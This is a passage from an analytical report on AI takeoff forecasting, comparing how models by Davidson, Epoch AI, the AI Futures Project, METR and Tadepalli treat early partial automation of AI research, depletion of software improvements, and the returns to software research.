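
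This trade-off follows from measuring AI with a single number. METR's simple model ties automation to effective compute, as do Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, according to the AI Futures Project. In such a model, an early discovery brings full automation closer by exactly as much as it improves the software. Early work can leave fewer improvements for later only by letting the laboratory reach full automation with fewer chips. Early work also raises the pace of progress against which people judge the jump.

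The effect of the extra depletion depends on how returns decline. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that the returns to software research fall in a straight line to zero at the limit, and that the pace of progress falls in proportion to returns if research inputs grow at the same rate. Path B has 12 percent less room left before the limit than path A, so by this rule its software progress after full automation would be about 3.5 orders of magnitude a year instead of 4.0. Applying the same penalty before full automation delays it by less than a month.

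Most of the softening in this example therefore comes from the higher baseline. Early help removes the eightfold jump even if the extra depletion has no effect, while depletion alone slows the pace afterwards by only an eighth.

This depletion is easy to count twice. The main version of the Forethought model starts at full automation, with 11 orders of magnitude left and an r of 1.2, and both figures already allow somewhat for improvements that earlier AI will have found. A forecaster who starts from 11 and then subtracts everything early AI will discover would therefore make takeoff look too soft. A variant that starts earlier and phases in AI's help raises the two figures to 14 and 1.7. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a reader asked why this variant produced a more dramatic takeoff when early help was supposed to leave less to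 find. Davidson replied that phasing in the help does slow takeoff if every other setting stays the same, but that removing the earlier allowances had a bigger effect.

Hardware grows on the same schedule on both paths, so depletion can shrink path B's lead but can't reverse it. The lead could be very large. If software progress on path B stayed at 4 orders of magnitude a year, it would use up the remaining 9.7 in 2.4 years, before path A had reached full automation, though progress would presumably slow near the limit.

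### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how path B changes under three assumptions. Path A, including its eightfold speed-up, stays the same, so each column shows only the effect of early help.

| Measure | Path A | Path B | B with a later ramp | B with a nearer software limit | B with experiments mattering more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation, years from now | 6.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
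| Second half of the distance, years | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Jump in software pace at full automation | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Software progress in the first year after, orders of magnitude | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Peak software pace, doublings per month | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

**A later ramp.** Here AI gives no help until the halfway point, after which its uplift doubles with every order of magnitude. None of the five measures changes sign. Full automation still comes earlier than on path A, and without a jump, but the laboratory saves only half as much time. There is also less warning, because full automation comes ten months after the pace of software progress doubles, rather than 1.7 years.

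If AI helps only over the last order of magnitude, full automation comes just five months earlier than on path A, and total progress rises from 1 to 4.5 orders of magnitude a year in under seven months. Few people would call that a soft takeoff, though strictly there is still no jump. Partial automation has to start early to hasten or soften takeoff much.

The ramp might also stop short of 8 if the last few tasks hold back the rest. Suppose the uplift climbs only to 4 before full automation, which arrives after 4.1 years and doubles the uplift. The laboratory then gets some of both effects.

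If the software limit is nearer, with only 9 orders of magnitude to gain at the start, 6 remain at full automation on path A and about 4.7 on path B. Software progress just after full automation is about a fifth slower on path B than on path A. First-year progress and peak pace, which had shown no difference, now indicate a softer takeoff on path B. The date barely changes, because the extra depletion takes effect mostly near the end.

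Path B would lose its time advantage only if the limit on software improvement were much nearer. If software could improve by only 4 orders of magnitude, hardware would have to supply the other 2, which would take four years however good the AI researchers were. If software could improve by only 3, path B would take at least six years, the same as path A. Some parts of AI software may be close to limits like these. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at half the maximum efficiency, so it can improve at most twofold.

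**A stronger role for experiment compute.** Path B has fewer chips than path A at every stage, which should slow its experiments. One way to include this is to multiply its software progress by

(chips on path B / chips on path A at the same distance)^e

The exponent e measures how much experiments depend on chips. The central guesses in the Forethought model imply an e of 0.3, the value used in the table, because compute has half the weight in research and research effort has an exponent of 0.6. Full automation arrives after 3.9 years instead of 3.3, with a twelfth as many chips as on path A, and AI's uplift to software progress is then 3.8 instead of 8.

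This assumption makes the most difference to what happens next. Software improves by about 2.1 orders of magnitude in the first year, roughly half as much as on path A. The pace rises as more chips arrive, but software reaches its limit before the laboratory makes up the whole shortfall, so the peak pace is also lower. As with the nearer limit, the result for both first-year progress and peak pace changes from no difference to a softer takeoff.

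Higher exponents strengthen the effect but don't reverse the order of arrival. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for experiment compute, path B takes 4.1 years and AI's uplift is 3.0 at the end. In the same online discussion, Davidson agreed that the pace of progress after full automation would be roughly proportional to compute, counting both the chips that run AI researchers and those used for experiments. In the extreme case where e is 0.9, ten times the chips makes software progress about eight times as fast. Path B takes 4.6 years in that case, and its uplift at full automation is only 1.9.

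METR's simulations show the same shift towards software. In simulations where AI automates nearly all AI research around 2030, each human or AI coder has much less compute than today. In those where this takes until about 2035, each has about the same amount as today.

The shortage of chips could also matter in a way that a single number can't capture, because improvements that work well only at large scale would be worth less to a laboratory with 1/22 as many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in basic training have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models but 2.5 for the largest. Forethought lowered its estimate of r from about 3 to 1.7 to allow for hardware staying at a fixed scale. It based this on image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 9 months by one estimate and every 16 months by another that held performance fixed.

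If software substitutes for chips less well than the example assumes, path B needs more of it. Suppose the extra 1.3 orders of magnitude that software supplies in place of hardware count for only half as much. Path B would then be about 0.7 orders of magnitude short of full automation after 3.3 years. It would need another two or three months, and would still finish more than two years before path A.

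## How the main forecasting models treat early automation

The worked example assumed that AI's help doubles with every two orders of magnitude of effective compute. Forecasters have to estimate how AI's help grows with compute, and modest changes to that estimate shift their predicted dates by years. Most forecasts account for depletion, though one well-known forecast left it out by mistake.

### Tasks that fall as effective compute grows

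Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. Its central assumption is how much more effective compute it takes to automate all the tasks than to automate 20 percent of them. As the AI Futures Project describes the model, research effort depends on the share of tasks automated, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI workers. This effort improves software, but further improvements get harder to find as software advances. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more tasks. This feedback loop hastens takeoff, while the growing difficulty of finding improvements softens it.

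Davidson gave about a 50 percent chance that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years, but only about a 30 percent chance for the tasks of AI research alone. Research tasks are among the economy's cognitive tasks, so AI can't take longer to reach all of them than to reach all cognitive tasks. The longer interval for research must therefore come from AI reaching the 20 percent mark there earlier. If AI could do a fifth of research tasks in 2027, a fifth of all cognitive tasks in 2029 and everything in 2031, takeoff would last four years measured over research and two measured over the economy.

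The model's weakest point is how it estimates compute requirements. Davidson estimated the compute needed for full automation by comparison with the human brain, and the AI Futures Project thinks that trends in AI's test results are now better evidence. With Davidson's original settings, the model's median date for AI that can do almost everything a person can was 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and updating those inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. But new data on growth can't determine the gap between the compute needed to automate the first 20 percent of tasks and the compute needed for the last one, and the length of takeoff depends directly on that gap. A comparison with the brain may suggest how much compute the last task needs, but it gives little idea how much less the first 20 percent need.

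Epoch AI's GATE treats automation the same way and also tracks how AI changes the wider economy, which in turn affects AI progress. Its median settings give 2034. According to the AI Futures Project, neither model's developers claim that it describes the period after full automation well. Both are more useful for estimating the date of full automation and for studying the years before it.

### Starting the clock at full automation

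Davidson and Houlden's later model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, begins its main run at full automation, with software progress at a median of 8 times its 2020–2024 pace. Early automation affects the result only through the starting values.

Full automation here means 30 AI copies per researcher, each working at 30 times human speed, the same workforce as in Forethought's interviews. Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of how this would affect software progress.

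| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five researchers for the total gain | 10 |
| Asking the same researchers about each source of gain separately | 28 |
| Asking researchers how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them | 21 |
| Adding up specific gains, for AI that automates coding | 5 |
| Adding up specific gains, for AI better than the best researchers | 417 |
| A simple formula for labour and compute | 15 |

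The formula gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so researchers who think 30 times as fast multiply progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they partly duplicate one another's work. Together, the two changes multiply progress by 15.

Nearly all the estimates of the initial speed-up are above 8. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easy improvements by the time the explosion starts. In their model, halving the initial speed-up doubles the length of the explosion. They lowered the starting value of r from 1.7 to 1.2 for the same reason. They expected about three orders of magnitude of software improvement by 2030, each of which would reduce r by 0.17.

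They warn that, even with these allowances, the main run probably overstates the explosion, because if full automation can speed up software progress 30-fold, the systems just before it may already have sped it up tenfold.

The 2020–2024 baseline is also out of date. Recent estimates, discussed below, suggest that by autumn 2026 AI had made total progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all progress and the whole gain came through software, software progress was about 2.4 times as fast. An eventual eightfold speed-up over the baseline would then require a further speed-up of only about 3.3 times.

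### How much software is left to improve

Early depletion matters more when the distance to the limits of software is short, as in the worked example.

Davidson and Houlden estimated this distance in two steps. They supposed that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10^28 arithmetic operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24. AI would then learn about 10,000 times less efficiently than people, or 100 to 1 million times less efficiently after allowing for uncertainty.

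Davidson and Houlden then estimated how far human learning is from the best possible. The largest factor is the brain's shortage of data. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, and a system with a better balance of the two might need 10 to 100,000 times less computation. People also spend most of their time learning things unrelated to their work, often from poor material, and evolution could not try every learning method. Multiplying all the factors gives a gain of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of this range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, which brings the total to between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude.

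Most of these factors are guesses, and Davidson and Houlden call the limit a massive remaining uncertainty. The total also far exceeds the largest well-documented gain they found, a 100-fold reduction over three years in the computation needed to train a model to GPT-2's level.

### The gradual ramp

To see what early automation would change, Davidson and Houlden also ran a version that starts with the AI of 2025. In it, AI's boost to software progress begins at 10 percent and climbs steadily over five years to the speed-up in the main run. This variant, mentioned earlier, raises r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the distance to the limits from 11 orders of magnitude to 14.

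| Progress achieved | Main run | Gradual ramp |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth in one year | 56% | 59% |
| At least 10 years' worth in one year | 17% | 32% |
| At least 3 years' worth in four months | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years' worth in four months | 12% | 24% |

The chance of ten years of progress in one year almost doubled, which Davidson and Houlden attribute to the more aggressive settings. These settings differ from the old ones in more than timing. In the ramp version, r falls to about 1.34 after three orders of magnitude of improvement, while the main run starts at 1.2. The simulated AI therefore has better returns left after the same amount of progress.

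A five-year ramp is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. Davidson and Houlden chose five years because they expected compute for AI development to keep growing quickly for about that long, which isn't evidence of how long automation takes. They added three orders of magnitude to cover the improvements during those years. But at the median speed-up, software progress during the ramp averages about 4.5 times its old pace of half an order of magnitude a year. That makes about 11 orders of magnitude in five years, so most of the explosion would happen before AI's boost was complete. Three orders of magnitude would take only about sixteen months at the same average pace.

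A shorter ramp would leave more improvements for the period of full automation, and with these settings would probably make the result even more dramatic.

Another problem has the opposite effect. The AI Futures Project suggests that the ramp version starts from unreasonable conditions, but does not elaborate. One such condition may be the strength of the feedback loop. From the first day, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 8 percent less time than the last at median settings, even before the rising boost is counted. The formula behind that figure assumes that research labour rises in step with software, as it would under full automation, but at the start AI's help adds only 10 percent.

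The ramp also runs on a fixed schedule. Better software speeds up progress but doesn't bring the full boost any sooner, so early automation can't hasten full automation in this version. The 32 percent figure isn't good evidence against softening either, because Davidson and Houlden changed too many other things at the same time.

### Why the AI 2027 date moved

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Their timelines model gave AI's early help with research a large role. With median settings, it predicted that January 2027 would bring a superhuman coder, an AI that can match a company's best programmers while working much faster and in many copies. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with a new one, whose median settings gave December 2031.

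| Reason for the change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less effect from AI's help before full coding automation | 2 years |
| New estimates, mainly of how AI's time horizon grows | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input | 1 year |

The two years in the top row arose because the old model left out depletion, so the boost from a constant uplift never faded, and because the forecasters hadn't noticed they were making this assumption.

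The old model also overestimated AI's early uplift. For the years between the present and the superhuman coder, it assumed that when AI was halfway to the superhuman coder in orders of magnitude of effective compute, the logarithm of its uplift would also be halfway to its final value. If the final uplift is 5, the uplift at the halfway point is the square root of 5, or about 2.2. Path B in the worked example follows the same rule. The new model has much lower uplift in the middle. About half of the difference came from a programming error, and the rest came from choosing a more optimistic rule than the new model implies.

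In the new model, AI first automates coding, while the choice of experiments still depends mainly on people. AI can do a growing share of coding tasks, but the tasks substitute poorly for one another, with a σ of about one third. Unlimited AI labour could therefore multiply coding capacity by at most 2.8 when half the tasks are automated, and by at most 32 when nine tenths are, according to the ceiling formula given earlier. Shortages of experiment compute further reduce the benefit to research. AI's research taste also improves, and becomes the main source of acceleration after coding is automated.

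The new model also has a slower takeoff, mostly for reasons unrelated to early automation. The forecasters asked whether better research taste alone could keep progress accelerating once AI did all the research. In the 2025 model, each doubling of uplift took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, the median doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before. Taste alone produces acceleration in 38 percent of simulations, and in 17 percent the acceleration is at least as strong as in the 2025 model. Growing compute and better coding speed up takeoff in the other simulations.

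### Early arrival and fast takeoff

In the AI Futures Model, simulations that reach full coding automation early also tend to have a fast takeoff. Among those with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 percent have stronger feedback from research taste than the 2025 model's median, compared with 17 percent of all simulations.

This correlation doesn't show that arriving early causes a fast takeoff, because some of the model's settings make automation more powerful both before and after coding is automated. In a simulation where AI labour is very useful, for example, both partial and full automation contribute more to research. The forecasters also built in part of the correlation by assuming that AI's research taste tends to improve quickly in worlds where its coding does.

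The correlation is still useful to a forecaster. If early automation helps more than expected, the model implies that takeoff will be faster as well as earlier. The argument for softening implies that more early help would make the jump in pace at full automation smaller. Both can be right, because the correlation holds across different possible worlds, while the softening argument compares the same world with and without early help.

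Kokotajlo was not sure the correlation was real. If full automation comes late, laboratories will have accumulated vast amounts of compute, and the first methods that work may use it very wastefully, leaving large efficiency gains for AI to find. Takeoff could then be extremely fast. This is the same hardware trade-off as between paths A and B.

### The forecasts of 2026

The two-year delay from weaker early uplift did not last. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved its forecasts earlier because AI's time horizon on coding tasks had been doubling faster than expected. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) moved the forecasts earlier again.

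| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August forecasts relied mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Lifland and colleagues had come to distrust time horizons because nobody knows what task length corresponds to full automation. They looked instead at uplift minus 1, the speed-up that AI adds. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, thought the added part was doubling every five months and expected full coding automation at an uplift of 20. Growing the added part from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model and Kokotajlo's other evidence moved the median earlier, to November 2027.

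In this approach, early uplift helps determine the date and is also the evidence used to estimate it, so an error in measuring uplift has a large effect on the forecast. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 was a compromise between a study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which was probably an underestimate, and a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4. If uplift had been 1.2, the same calculation would require 6.6 doublings and give a date a year later.

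The AI Futures Project made two technical changes to its model that also concern early automation. Until August, the model assumed that human researchers alone produced the current pace of progress. AI was already contributing, so the model overestimated the human share and its dates were too early. The new version also simulates the retraining that laboratories must do before they can use their software improvements, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their own model, the results hardly changed.

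The largest revision came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that the pace of progress there had doubled and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had made total progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

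The forecasters all now expect AI to take over AI research during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. Their definition of this no longer requires AI to work 30 times faster than people, so it is close to what this report calls full automation. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, full automation arrives in July or September 2027. Projecting from staff members' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Among simulations in which AI's speed-up reaches 1.7 by November 2026, half reach full automation by February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moves the dates later, because most simulations that reach 1.7 accelerate more sharply than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over that period.

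Selecting simulations in this way makes full use of the correlation between early uplift and fast takeoff. But if a model gave the observed result a very low probability, the model may be wrong, and the few simulations that match the result would then be an unreliable guide to what comes next. The measurement is also uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. At the bottom of the range given earlier, the pace would have been only 1.3 times as fast. If AI caused the same share of that acceleration, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.2, which is no more than the forecasters' figure for May.

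Other evidence suggests that progress has been slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace in February 2026, and revised this to about 75 percent in July. In August, the amount by which AI speeds up software research was further behind the scenario than the other measures. By November, a new estimate of that speed-up by Lifland and colleagues was five months ahead of the scenario. Either research sped up very suddenly, or at least one of these estimates is far from correct.

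Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people changed their minds too quickly. Tadepalli points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, not whether automated research would lead to AI that outdoes experts in every field. That further step may depend on data from outside AI research, which laboratories can't produce just by working faster. Tadepalli also thinks that more experiment compute probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. The first objection weakens only the forecast for what follows full automation. The second lowers the estimate of early uplift, which also weakens the forecast for full automation itself.

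### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa built a version with eight, partly to see which parameters mattered. In his version, as effective compute grows, the share of research tasks that AI automates rises slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, and slowly again near 100 percent. The model also accounts for depletion. Kwa's median date for 99 percent automation is in 2032.

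Current uplift sets the starting point on the curve. Kwa's guess for January 2026 is 25 to 50 percent automation, or a labour uplift of 1.33 to 2. The date the model predicts also depends on how much further effective compute has to grow, and how quickly. Kwa's figures at the time implied growth of about 13-fold a year, with software improving fivefold and compute growing 2.6-fold.

The table shows how long AI would take to reach 99 percent automation if effective compute kept growing at that pace. The slope of the curve is the growth in effective compute needed to raise automation from 50 to 73 percent of tasks, which Kwa put between about 4.5-fold and 67-fold.

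| Tasks automated in January 2026 | Slope of the curve | Years to 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | middle of Kwa's range | 6.3 |
| 50% | middle of Kwa's range | 5.1 |
| 37.5% | steep (4.5-fold) | 3.0 |
| 37.5% | shallow (67-fold) | 8.4 |

Raising current uplift from the bottom to the top of Kwa's range brings the forecast date forward by little more than a year, while changing the slope of the curve moves it by more than five years. In Kwa's own sensitivity test, the slope and the strength of depletion likewise move the date most, and the other parameters have modest effects.

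With the middle of Kwa's ranges, the constant pace in the table gives a date around autumn 2031, quite close to the model's median. Early automation in the model therefore does little more than offset depletion and slower growth in chips and staff, largely because Kwa gave labour a small role. In the middle of the ranges, the speed of software progress rises with labour raised to an exponent of about 0.21. Going from 37.5 to 99 percent automation multiplies research labour by 62, but speeds up software progress by a factor of only 2.4. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the factor would be almost 10.

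METR's later findings at Anthropic are hard to reconcile with such a small role for labour. Under the assumptions above, AI had made software progress 2.4 times as fast by the autumn of 2026. With an exponent of 0.21, this would require AI to have automated about 98 percent of research tasks, or 92 percent with the highest exponent in Kwa's range. Neither figure is plausible if Anthropic's AI was completing 26 percent of research work with only high-level supervision in August. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed or the estimate of 2.4 is too high.

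Kwa's model covers the approach to full automation but not the takeoff afterwards. The share of automated tasks approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, so people always limit the pace. The model also treats research taste and engineering as a single skill. In the AI Futures Model, much of the acceleration after coding is automated comes from AI with better research taste than any person, and Kwa's model has no equivalent. Kwa accepts that takeoff could be faster than this model suggests if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

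### The models compared

All these models except *AI 2027*'s timelines model include depletion, but only as a general rise in difficulty. In none of them can AI run out of the kinds of discovery it can make while people still have plenty left, as it can in the apple-picking model. The models also address different questions, since one that starts at full automation can't show whether early help makes full automation arrive sooner, and one that never reaches it can't show how large the jump would be.

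| Model | How partial automation enters | Depletion | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | AI does more tasks as effective compute grows | Counted | About a 30% chance that AI goes from 20% to 100% of research tasks in under 3 years |
| GATE | As above, with effects on the wider economy | Counted | AI able to do almost everything people can in 2034 |
| Davidson and Houlden's main run (2025) | Only through lower starting values | Counted | 17% chance of 10 years' progress in one |
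| Davidson and Houlden's gradual ramp (2025) | A boost that grows over a fixed five years | Counted | 32% chance of 10 years' progress in one |
| *AI 2027* timelines model (2025) | Uplift rises early and steadily | Left out by mistake | Superhuman coder in January 2027 |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Coding first, then research taste | Counted | Superhuman coder in December 2031 |
| AI Futures Model, simulations matching a 1.7-fold speed-up (November 2026) | As above, with much stronger early uplift | Counted | Full automation in February 2027 |
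| METR's simple model (February 2026) | People do the tasks AI can't, and AI's share never reaches 100% | Counted | 99% automation in 2032 |

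## Whether AI progress pays for the next round of research

Early gains compound only if each software improvement increases research output by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Forethought gives the example of a laboratory that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling needs only 50 percent more papers than the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up.

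The returns to software research, r, are about 0.63 in the slowing laboratory and 1.7 in the accelerating one. Under full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1. If AI supplies only half of research output, r must be above 2.

### Estimating r from human research

Nobody has yet observed fully automated research, so researchers estimate r from work done by people. When research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, both of which are hard to measure. If efficiency doubles every eight months and effort every twelve, r is 1.5.

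Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found their best data in computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, estimate how much each change improves its play. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

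Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that the same project found median values above 1 in four other fields, from 1.1 for linear programming, a method of allocating limited resources, to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. But each estimate uses a single average growth rate for efficiency, so it's impossible to check whether the equation fits. The image-recognition data also measure the computing power needed to train a system, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. For these reasons Epoch AI gives more weight to chess, although chess programs have little in common with language models.

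Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought started from much the same evidence in 2025 but estimated a higher r. They argued that measures of training efficiency miss two large sources of progress. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning could raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities, as opposed to existing abilities achieved with less compute, could plausibly double it again. Their best guess was an r of 1 to 4 if hardware keeps growing as it has in the past, and 0.5 to 2 if it stays fixed.

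Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r for language models in two ways. Using the number of published papers as research effort gives 1.89. Their other method uses OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year after late 2022, and its spending on compute, which grew about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. In continuous growth rates, with software efficiency growing at 1.1 a year (threefold), the calculation is

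r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

| Estimate | Field | Measure of research effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | Publishing authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
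| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | not given |
| Forethought | AI software as a whole | Judgement from several fields | 1–4 | |

The two figures for language models differ by a factor of two, mainly because they measure effort differently. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from image recognition. OpenAI's figures leave out the academic research that the company builds on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. Measuring effort by staff alone would also raise r, to 1.29 on the same data.

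### When hardware stops growing

All these estimates come from years in which researchers had more computing power each year. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. Under Ho and Whitfill's weights, AI labour would supply only a third of the growth in research effort that labour and compute used to supply together. They therefore divide their estimates by three, which brings all of the estimates below 1 (1.89 becomes 0.63, and 0.96 becomes 0.32).

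Forethought has a reply, which is that better software makes experiments cheaper. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on that scale. But experiments also got cheaper in the past, so a fair calculation has to count this as part of past research effort as well. Adding software's growth of 1.1 to that of compute gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 2.4 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.58

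Dividing by three is then unnecessary, because experiments grow along with AI labour. Experiments that need fewer resources therefore raise the returns from 0.32 to 0.58, a large improvement but still well below 1.

The two possible doublings that Eth and Davidson proposed would together raise even 0.32 to about 1.3, enough to close the gap. The dispute therefore depends heavily on gains from new abilities and better use of finished models, the kinds of software progress that researchers have measured least well.

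Hardware will probably keep growing in practice, and AI may help it grow. A separate Forethought note gives a 50 percent chance that better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating after full automation. The chance rises to 75 percent if AI also designs better chips, and to 90 percent if AI and robots also build them. These figures ignore regulation and other human limits. They also don't cover how soon progress would accelerate, and new factories take far longer to build than new software.

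### Early automation and a falling r

However high r is today, it must eventually fall, because a fixed amount of hardware can support only a limited amount of intelligence. Forethought concludes that an explosion is more likely if full automation comes early, because r will have had less time to fall.

This is a good argument if full automation proves easier than expected, but not if it comes early because AI has been finding software improvements. r falls with the number of improvements already made, not with time. In the worked example with two laboratories, the one with early AI help had made about 1.3 orders of magnitude more software improvement by the time it reached full automation. At the rate of decline that Davidson and Houlden assumed, this would lower r by about 0.2, from their starting value of 1.2 to roughly 1. Early help could therefore bring full automation forward and also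 turn an accelerating takeoff into a steady one.

### Two conditions instead of one

Using a single r assumes that many weak researchers can substitute for one excellent researcher. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

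Tadepalli replaces the single threshold with two conditions, both of which must hold for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. AI must take over research tasks fast enough, and the compute needed for a given amount of AI labour must fall fast enough. This fall increases the supply of AI research labour, as population growth does for human research labour. If AI labour needs less compute but takes over few new tasks, the work left to people imposes the ceiling described earlier. If AI takes over more tasks but its labour needs as much compute as before, the same chips have to cover more work, and each task gets less AI labour.

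In this model, people always do some share of the tasks, however small. Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on how fast that share shrinks, so the model can use data from partial automation instead of assuming full automation.

The efficiency returns are the growth rate of AI's efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year, so the returns are 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain progress. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely.

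| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Weight | Efficiency returns from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training language models to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition systems to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training language models, leaving out gains that depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

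The weights are a judgement, and the result depends on them. Equal weights would give efficiency returns of 0.92, and leaving out the lowest estimate would give 1.26.

That lowest estimate comes from a study that retrained older models with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on a model's scale. This makes progress on fixed hardware look harder, though perhaps not as hard as the figure of 0.10 suggests, because a laboratory that already had enormous data centres could still look for new methods that work well at that scale.

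### From time horizons to automated tasks

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to infer how fast AI takes them over. Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. The share of research left to people is then the share of working hours spent on the longer tasks.

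The share of work left to people depends on how common long tasks are. Tadepalli assumes that beyond a certain task length, each doubling of AI's time horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining human work. METR's test tasks suggest that this fraction is about 60 percent. If people still did half of the work, three successive doublings would cut their share to 20 percent, then 8 percent, then 3 percent.

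Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, but some of that came from growing compute. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to software and discards the rest. The capability returns are

(k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R) = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Here k describes how quickly long tasks become rare, s is software's share, and g_h and g_R are the yearly growth rates of time horizons and research staff. As before, σ is the ease of substituting between tasks. Each doubling of research effort divides the human share of tasks by about 2.5.

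The estimate of 3.45 is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests. The value of k comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours, while research projects can last months. METR also chose these tasks to test AI, so their lengths may not match how researchers spend their time. Including all tasks of an hour or more from the same data lowers both k, to 0.52, and the capability returns, to about 1.4. If tasks also couldn't substitute for one another at all, the returns would be only 0.5.

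Time horizons could also rise without AI gaining every skill that research needs. Ord notes that even an infinite time horizon would show perfect reliability only on the kinds of tasks in METR's tests. The AI might still be poor at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas.

### What the 49 percent means

To allow for these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs.

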